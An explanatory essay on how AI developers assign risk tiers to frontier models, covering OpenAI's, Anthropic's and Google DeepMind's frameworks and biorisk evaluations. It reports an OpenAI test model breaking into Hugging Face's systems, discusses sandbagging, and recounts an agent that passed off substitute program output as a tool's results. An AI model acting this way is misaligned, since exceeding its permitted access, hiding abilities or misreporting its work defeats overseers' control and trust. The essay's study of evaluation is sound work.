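# When an AI model's risk tier and its measured capability disagree

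## How developers set risk tiers and measure what a model can do

Companies that build the most capable AI models sort them into risk tiers, and a model's tier determines which protections it must have before anyone uses or releases it. They can put a model in the wrong tier. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 7 August, OpenAI announced that new tests of its upcoming model Astra meant it could not rule out a rating of "Critical", its top tier (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed that rating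 on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

A risk tier is the level of danger that a developer or regulator officially assigns to a model. Measured capability is what tests, trials or observed behaviour show the model can do. A capability threshold is a written description of an ability, and a model that has the ability belongs in a higher tier. Developers publish their thresholds in a safety framework, along with the safeguards for each tier, such as refusals, misuse filters, monitoring and protection of the model's files against theft. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, counted twelve companies with such a framework, nine of which used capability thresholds.

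Measured capability is an estimate of a model's true capability, which nobody observes directly. The estimate depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance. A developer under-rates a model by giving it a lower tier than its true capability calls for, and over-rates it by giving it a higher one.

### One model's path through OpenAI's process

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because OpenAI states its thresholds briefly and names the people who decide. Suppose the company has trained a new coding model and wants to sell access to it.

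Before a model exists, the developer's staff write a threat model, an account of how some ability of an AI system could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks an area of ability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, net new (out of reach with the tools of about 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met all five conditions in 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (using AI to speed up AI research).

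Each area has two thresholds. A capability is High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly worse, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented one. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws useful in real operations. A model is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's makers do not yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise new attack strategies against hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only "a high level desired goal".

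This wording contains no numbers. Someone has to decide what counts as "reasonably hardened" and how many systems are "many", and two competent people could disagree about the same test results. The Critical threshold for self-improvement is more exact. One of its two versions is a model that produces a generational advance, like the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. But nobody could confirm this until the acceleration had been under way for months, and OpenAI itself labels it a lagging indicator.

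The framework covers the coding model because OpenAI plans to release it. It also covers any agentic system (one that acts by itself over many steps) that substantially advances the frontier, even if only employees use it. A smaller model that OpenAI derives from one below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think its abilities have jumped.

OpenAI starts with automated tests it calls Scalable Evaluations. These measure proxies, such as a set of hacking exercises that might stand in for the ability to attack a real company. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which the model may have reached High or Critical. The testers try to match what a determined attacker could get out of the model. They use its strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools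 and lets it work through long tasks). If OpenAI meant to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the testers would also train it further, as an attacker could. But OpenAI treats the results of any single round of this testing as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, because scaffolding keeps improving.

If the automated results are inconclusive, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", which may involve experts testing the model by hand, a laboratory study or an evaluation by an outside organisation.

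In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI notes that some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. The exercises are usually easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably cannot attack a well-defended company, but one that passes may not be able to either. Some results therefore leave OpenAI unable to rule the threshold out or show that the model has crossed it. The company writes that it has sometimes treated models in this position as having crossed. This places them in a precautionary tier, meaning a higher tier assigned because the developer could not rule the threshold out.

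Staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI describes the group as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of version 2. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a deep dive. A score above the indicative threshold does not decide the finding by itself, because the group also considers how sound the tests were and any other evidence.

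If the group decides that the coding model is High, the next document is a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways this release could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains with them in place. OpenAI separates harm by malicious users from harm by a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions. For malicious users, it can argue that the model reliably refuses to help them, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy customers have access. The group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts preparing the safeguards before the formal rating.

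OpenAI's requirements at High depend on the area. In cybersecurity, security controls apply during development, large-scale internal use requires safeguards against a misaligned model, and external release requires safeguards against misuse. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI lists no condition for internal use, and in self-improvement it requires only the security controls.

A model at the Critical threshold requires sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. When OpenAI wrote version 2 of the framework, it had not worked out what those safeguards would be. In all three areas, reaching Critical meant halting further development until OpenAI had specified them, and the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold. By the time OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite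 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company already thought that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision on release and on how much remaining risk to accept. This leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

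*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, judged version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but still "totally inadequate", especially on misalignment. It also complained that OpenAI did not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide. That seems right, since the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no measure of "sufficiently".

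Version 2 focuses on release and covers development mainly through the security controls and the Critical tier. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI adds a required safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. It has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

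### The four levels of 2023

In the first version of its framework, a beta dated December 2023, OpenAI (2023) graded each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical. Testers were to grade every model twice using the same evaluations, once without its safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or below, and continue developing it only if that grade was high or below. The grade without safeguards determined how strongly OpenAI had to protect the model from theft.

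In 2025 OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". It could release models at either level, so the distinction didn't affect its release decisions. But the change also removed information about how models below High differed. METR notes that OpenAI had placed o1-preview and o1-mini at medium for biological threats because they could help experts plan, and had described the model behind its deep research product, without safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Under version 2 all three would carry the same label, below High.

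OpenAI also stopped grading each model twice, once without its safeguards and once with them. It now calls re-running capability tests with the safeguards switched on a "flawed approach". A model that refuses the test questions will look weak, but a user who gets around the refusals has access to its full ability. The Safeguards Report replaced the second grade with evidence on each safeguard separately.

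Some thresholds also changed. In 2023 a model was critical in cybersecurity if it could produce zero-day exploits "across all software projects". The 2025 definition is easier to meet because it refers to "many" critical systems. The biology threshold became harder to meet. The 2023 definition of critical included a model that enabled anyone, with no training, to create a known threat, and the 2025 version has no such clause. A revised definition can therefore change a model's tier even when the model stays the same.

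### Thresholds at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, originally used numbered AI Safety Levels based on the biosafety levels that laboratories follow when they handle dangerous pathogens. Higher numbers meant stricter rules on security and deployment, so a single number stood for both the danger of the model and the strength of its protections. Anthropic later separated the two. In version 2.2, which METR quotes, a Capability Threshold marks when protections must increase, and a set of Required Safeguards defines by how much. That version has two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lower one resembles OpenAI's High threshold in biology, since both concern help to people with basic technical training. The upper one concerns substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately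 resourced states and has no close equivalent in OpenAI's list. Anthropic rewrote the policy again in 2026.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company traces the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and identifies the minimal set of abilities needed to follow them. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) required evaluations of how near a model was to a level, which were meant to give early warning. In the announcement of version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a level. This margin is meant to limit the damage if a test somewhat underestimates what a model can do. OpenAI's indicative thresholds can provide a similar margin if the company sets them low enough.

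The newsletter commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists four versions of Google's framework, the most recent being version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. The *Frontier Safety Framework* now has Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains, alongside the Critical Capability Levels. The commentary considers this an improvement, but finds the new governance section thin and notes that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

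Tiers at different companies are hard to compare, even where the names match, largely because the companies use different baselines to measure uplift. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Meta considers how far its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model would presumably rate as less risky once rivals release similar ones. Two companies could therefore get the same result from the same trial, follow their own rules correctly and assign different tiers.

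### OpenAI's second set of tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second scheme, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI says in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new framework has three tiers. For cyber attacks and biological weapons, Tier 2 closely follows the Preparedness Framework's High level, and Tier 3 repeats its Critical level nearly word for word. Tier 1 covers everything below Tier 2, so it in a sense restores the lower end of the scale that OpenAI removed in 2025.

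The table sets out the cyber tiers side by side. The 2023 column is approximate.

| What the model can do | 2023 level | Version 2 (2025) | Governance framework (2026) | What version 2 requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help on a par with public resources, or technical help with known methods of attack | Low or medium | No tier | Tier 1 | Nothing specific to a tier |
| Automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable flaws | High, in other words | High | Tier 2 | Security controls in development; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use; misuse safeguards for release |
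| Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or attack by new strategies from a bare goal | Critical, with a higher bar | Critical | Tier 3 | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

The two frameworks match less closely elsewhere. For loss of control, the governance framework has tiers defined by a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive and to evade monitoring, while the Preparedness Framework has thresholds only for self-improvement. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory. The governance framework also defines harm as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, much less than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework. Despite this difference, their thresholds in cybersecurity and biology are almost identical. The most likely explanation is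 that OpenAI took the governance framework's definition of harm from the statutes and its thresholds from existing practice.

### How a tier and a capability come apart

OpenAI under-rated the model that attacked Hugging Face and guarded it as though it were less capable than it was. The cause may be a poor test, too little elicitation, or sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms during testing. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the abilities it studies but has not yet set thresholds for.

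Over-rating is harder to detect than under-rating. If a model in a high tier does no harm, its safeguards may have worked, or it may never have had the ability to cause that harm. A model would be over-rated if, for example, a developer put it in the High tier for biology because the developer could not rule out that it met the threshold, and a laboratory trial then found that it gave novices no help.

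A tier can also become outdated after it is correctly assigned. For example, a developer might rate a coding model below High, and a year later someone might build scaffolding that lets the same model run an attack from start to finish. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by reassessing a model when it significantly changes how it offers the model, such as by letting customers fine-tune it or publishing the weights, if the old reports no longer fit. Under the governance framework, further training, riskier integrations or a serious incident can oblige OpenAI to update its published report on a model in the European Union, and every six months it must at least consider an update for its most capable models. Scaffolding built by outsiders is harder to account for because it can make a model more dangerous without any decision by OpenAI, so the company depends on monitoring the field and retesting.

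Some abilities have no risk tier. In 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four levels for persuasion, the highest for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Version 2 has none, because OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and moved it to other policies. A model that reached the old highest level would now cross no threshold in the Preparedness Framework, whatever its test results. The governance framework lists harmful manipulation as a risk but sets no working tiers for it, and OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits the problem better than testing before.

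### Capability, risk and perceived risk

In everyday talk and in some of the frameworks, "risk" covers more than one thing. Capability is what a model can do, given its tools. Risk is the likelihood and scale of harm, which also depends on who has access to the model, whether the safeguards hold and how well defended the targets are. A very capable model in a sealed research environment may pose less risk than a mediocre one that anybody can download. The 2023 framework blurred the two, since its "risk levels" mostly described capability. Version 2 separates them more clearly, with one report on capability and another on safeguards and remaining risk.

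OpenAI's rule on what it calls marginal risk allows the safeguards it requires for a model to change while the model's capability, and so its tier, stays the same. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area, on the reasoning that the danger already exists and its own restraint prevents less of it. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other company.

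Perceived risk is how dangerous people believe a model is, and it changes with test results, incidents and publicity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra had underscored growing risks. Both were discoveries about models that already existed. The model that broke into Hugging Face was presumably just as capable the day before, when OpenAI saw no need to monitor it. An alarming headline can also raise the perceived risk of a model whose measured capability has not changed, and a long quiet period can lower it for a model that nobody has tested properly.

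## When the tests are unclear: raise the tier at once, or wait for evidence of danger

When tests neither rule out a capability threshold nor show that the model has crossed it, the developer still has to choose a tier before release. A developer following a precautionary rule moves the model to the higher tier until someone rules the threshold out, while one following an evidence-first rule keeps it in the lower tier until someone shows that it makes serious harm easier in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied the precautionary rule to biological weapons, and OpenAI has since applied it to cyber attacks. Most of the argument is about biology, because nobody can run a fully realistic test of whether a model helps people make a weapon, and researchers disagree about how much the substitute tests prove.

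### How Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. All its earlier models had run under the baseline, ASL-2. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model requires ASL-3 once it reaches the lower of the company's two weapons thresholds, meaning it can give significant help to people with only a basic technical education. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, but did not claim that it did.

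Most of Anthropic's tests, like many of OpenAI's, can help show that a model has not crossed a threshold but cannot show that it has. Tests that can show a model has crossed one are much harder to run and usually involve trials with human participants, as Anthropic notes in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model.

In the test closest to the threshold, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times. Under the same rubric, the uplift from Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's previous model, was 1.53 times.

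Anthropic's threat analysis treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and one of 5 times or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was on the acceptable side, and every participant still made critical mistakes. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the result was "sufficiently close" to the line that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That seems right for such a small trial. Both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, and if the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, with the Opus 4 group's average unchanged, the uplift would have been nearly 2.9 times.

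The thresholds are harder to defend. Ho and Berg's review for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), points out that a fivefold uplift over a baseline of 25% would need a score of 125%. Anthropic does not publish the rubric or the range of possible scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether any model could reach the upper threshold.

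The other biology results were mixed.

| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Anthropic's lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the planning trial | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× |
| Virology task 1, five attempts | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 |
| Virology task 2, five attempts | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.720 | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 |
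| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Concern from 27 of 33 |

Opus 4 scored above the rule-in line on one virology task and between the rule-out and rule-in lines on the other. On the weapons questions it did no better than Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic considers that test unreliable because people grade it by hand. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the models over three days, thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, but they also saw it make errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

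Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, at the same time and kept it at ASL-2. Its virology scores were too high to rule the threshold out, so on those tests alone the precautionary rule would have put it in the higher tier. Anthropic had other evidence for the lower tier, since the uplift was only 1.70 times and Deloitte found Sonnet 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. But the uplift figure came from an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the final one. Even a company that follows the precautionary rule has to decide which uncertain results count, and Anthropic could have defended either tier for Sonnet 4.

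### The protections, and the promise to reconsider them

ASL-3 added protections against misuse and theft. For misuse, Anthropic introduced classifiers, separate models that scan Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of content about weapons (at first only biological ones). They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic also reviews traffic afterwards, pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, and watches public forums and black markets for new ones. It can exempt vetted organisations whose legitimate work the classifiers would block.

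Anthropic uses more than 100 security controls to guard against theft. For example, two people must authorise access to the model's weights, and a limit on outgoing data slows anyone trying to copy them. The weights are very large files, so copying them would take long enough to give the company a chance to notice.

Anthropic gave two reasons for applying the protections before it knew whether Opus 4 required them. It wanted them ready before a model needed them, and it expected the first version to have faults that only practice would reveal. It also said that it was still testing the model and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) says that the company was still applying the classifiers to the Opus 4 family, and to no other models.

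### OpenAI's precautionary High tiers

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry, where the threshold is being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and each improvement since then looked minor by itself. OpenAI worried that a series of small improvements could take a model over the threshold without any one of them prompting a change of tier.

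The results do look like a small step. The agent scored no higher than earlier models on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, though all the models, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent scored highest among OpenAI's models but below the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. In another SecureBio test, the agent failed to run a biological design tool, wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's.

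OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from other fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgement. They expected that an undergraduate would still lack practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. This makes it harder to argue that the model meets a threshold about novices, though the experts also worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

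An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards, even though the company could not be sure the agent would enable a novice. The safeguards included refusals and a system that passed suspicious requests to expert reviewers. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists the decision to assign High without definitive evidence among the practices that other developers should copy.

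OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, to be below its High threshold for cybersecurity, but expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future". It rated the later GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable but still below High. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because, it wrote in the system card, "we cannot rule out the possibility" that the model was capable enough. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and, according to its *Cyber Safety*, used automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Critics later disputed whether these safeguards met OpenAI's own requirements.

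Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI believed the model had reached a dangerous level of skill, although the same article quoted the company as saying it lacked definitive evidence. A tier assigned as a precaution has the same name and safeguards as one based on demonstrated capability, so people easily mistake the first for the second.

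### The case for acting before the danger is proven

The main argument for the precautionary rule is that clear evidence may come too late. Anthropic found that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to work out which side of it the model is on. A company that waits for an answer must either delay the release or release the model with weaker protections in the meantime. If the model then turns out to be over the threshold, the company can add classifiers, but it cannot recover stolen weights or take back help the model has already given. Anthropic calls biological misuse a low-probability, high-impact risk. The precautionary rule is attractive mainly if setting the tier too low is far worse than setting it too high, and that comparison needs its own evidence.

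Ho and Berg give qualified support from outside the companies. They reviewed the published biology tests of eight AI developers and found that four of them, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had apparently released none. The others relied heavily on benchmarks, which are question sets that a computer can mark. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they still judged Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. Low scores would have been reassuring. The models' high scores are ambiguous, but they make the danger too plausible to dismiss.

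### Abilities that the tests miss

Shortly before the Opus 4 decision, Collman, Rogero and Brewer made a more radical criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, that the precautionary rule isn't cautious enough. They wrote the essay for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but it represents only their own views. They argue that a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, and that developers treat it as an upper bound whenever they conclude that a model lacks an ability because they didn't find it.

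The precautionary rule applies only when the results are worrying enough to leave doubt. If a model has a dangerous ability but the testers never find the prompt that brings it out, or the model deliberately underperforms, its scores will look low. The company will then conclude that the model hasn't reached the threshold and leave it in the lower tier, without ever applying the rule. Collman and his co-authors add that highly capable models are the most likely to be able to hide an ability, so the tests may become least trustworthy when they matter most. There may be only a short period in which testers can detect a given ability, or none.

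Collman and colleagues also criticise what the frameworks leave out. Anthropic promised in its policy to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat, but it set aside highly persuasive AI because it did not yet understand the subject well enough. None of the five frameworks they examined included a way to estimate how likely the company was to miss a dangerous ability. They contrast this with NASA, which publishes numerical estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would stop.

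This objection is largely correct. Both companies concede the point about lower bounds, OpenAI explicitly in the ChatGPT agent system card, but conceding it is not the same as estimating how large the error is. Gaps in coverage are also easy to find. ASL-3 applies to both chemical and biological weapons, yet Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own on Opus 4 and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes. OpenAI also underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, which is the kind of failure the essay describes.

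The objection supports either a wider margin, with protections that start well below the threshold, or a halt to development, which is closer to what the three authors want. None of this favours waiting for evidence, because a developer who misses an ability in testing won't have proof of it either.

### Whether a precautionary tier ever comes down

The opposite complaint is that precautionary tiers only go up. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it carried over the High biology tier from ChatGPT agent and repeated that it had no definitive evidence of danger. Six months later it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, "like other recent models", so a precaution first taken for one product had become the normal rating for a line of models.

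To lower a model's tier, a developer needs a test that the model fails, and models now pass many of the tests once used for this. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, expert virologists average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten that score while Anthropic still considered it safe at ASL-2, so the test could not rule out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4. Ho and Berg show that other public biology benchmarks have the same problem. Developers can still use harder tests and trials with people, but both are slow, and the next model is usually ready before the results are. A company then has little reason to lower the tier of a model it is about to replace with a better one.

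OpenAI's reasoning about small steps makes a reduction in tier even less likely. If many minor gains can add up to crossing the threshold, then the fact that a new model improved only slightly is never a reason to lower the tier.

A precautionary rule can also cover too many models. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, where yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. The lab evaluated recent models from several companies, including some that anyone can download. For biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most of them belonged in the yellow zone, and said that firmer claims would require more detailed threat modelling. This uncertainty may reflect something about the model, or only that nobody has yet worked out how an attack would happen, but a precautionary rule would raise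 the tier in both cases.

How much this matters depends on the tier. If models keep improving, an early High rating in biology may eventually become accurate, and Anthropic describes the extra computing its classifiers need as moderate. The same rule would be much more demanding at OpenAI's Critical tier, where it could mean halting development. If a company can't say what evidence would lower a model's tier, its temporary measure is in effect permanent. Anthropic did say in advance that it might remove the ASL-3 protections, but it didn't say what result would be enough.

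### The case for waiting

People who prefer to wait for evidence think the tests measure the wrong thing. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the dispute from the position of an AI company's chief executive. Models score in the top 1% of entrants to the Biology Olympiad, and some people conclude that they could soon teach terrorists to make a deadly flu. Others reply that such tests show only how well a model repeats information anyone could look up. When Boaz Barak of OpenAI announced the agent's High tier, he acknowledged this second view in a post that *GPT Agent Is Standing By* reproduces.

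Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) defend a more careful version in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. In the 2024 preprint, they ask policymakers to focus on more accurate threat models and on experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. They oppose relying on or requiring assessments that "lack theoretical validity or methodological rigor". For risk tiers, this would mean that a high score on a question set could justify an experiment but should not by itself decide the tier.

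The more specific objections concern laboratory work. Sceptics doubt that anyone can learn tacit knowledge from a chatbot, meaning skill that is hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye when cells are unhealthy. They also say that making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Ho and Berg accept that existing tests barely address either obstacle. They think sceptics may exaggerate both, because virologists don't single out hands-on skill as the main barrier, and a fair number of people already have access to suitable laboratories.

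SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* responds directly to the demand for laboratory proof. The author agrees that a trial in a real laboratory would be the strongest evidence, but ranks automated tests between such trials and theoretical arguments, which are the weakest. Someone who accepts only laboratory trials ignores information that should shift their estimate, even if it can't settle the question.

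Until recently there was very little top-grade evidence. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic, and that trial was the paper-based planning exercise. (Ho and Berg also mention a text-based trial that Meta ran for its earlier Llama 3.) In 2024 Anthropic tried a small laboratory study with eight people and basic procedures. It saw no sign that Claude helped, but the people without Claude also did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than sceptics suppose. The result also weakens the case for restricting models, at least for simple procedures, because safeguards on a model do little about a task that people can already do without one.

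### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had said it was helping to pay for a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. This is almost certainly that study, because the paper lists the same two funders.

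The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could do without the restrictions on their public versions. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. Over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory.

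Five tasks together stood in for the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants learned to measure small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a virus and measured genetic material. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each had come from. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three central tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

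Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is one person, and the researchers had expected the rate to be higher with AI.

Other measures favoured the AI group. Its members succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, though this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. They also finished cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers split tasks two to five into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group completed the step.

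The researchers then combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI makes success in a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a drop of about a quarter in the chance of success to more than a doubling. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. The researchers designed this post-hoc analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the measure they had fixed beforehand.

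### Why the trial settles so little

A trial can detect a difference only if enough people succeed. Hong's team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that, by the team's calculation, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard calculation suggests that raising that chance to 80% would take more than 300 people in each group.

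The finding of "no significant difference" leaves open whether there was any uplift. The results that suggest uplift are small, mostly uncertain, and come partly from analyses that the researchers added later. The trial counts most heavily against a very large effect, because if the AI model had turned most novices into competent virologists, the difference would have been obvious even with 153 people.

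Hong's estimate of uplift is not directly comparable with Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times, which weakens a further argument for waiting. Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the trial, and the upper end of the estimate is 2.62, just below the limit. On its face, this comes close to ruling out the threshold that Anthropic could not rule out in May 2025. But Anthropic compared scores for complete plans, whereas Hong's figure of 1.42 describes success in one typical laboratory task, and a weapon would require many tasks in sequence. The trial also provided the laboratory and materials, and its participants could not practise or study outside their sessions. A determined attacker might face harder obstacles and also work on them for much longer. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

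The trial confirms that test scores can overstate how much a model helps in practice. The team chose the models for their strong results on biology benchmarks, and some of them beat experts on questions about this sort of work. In the laboratory, however, the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice could not detect. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, the AI users lost confidence that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that they were missing out. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed in cell culture.

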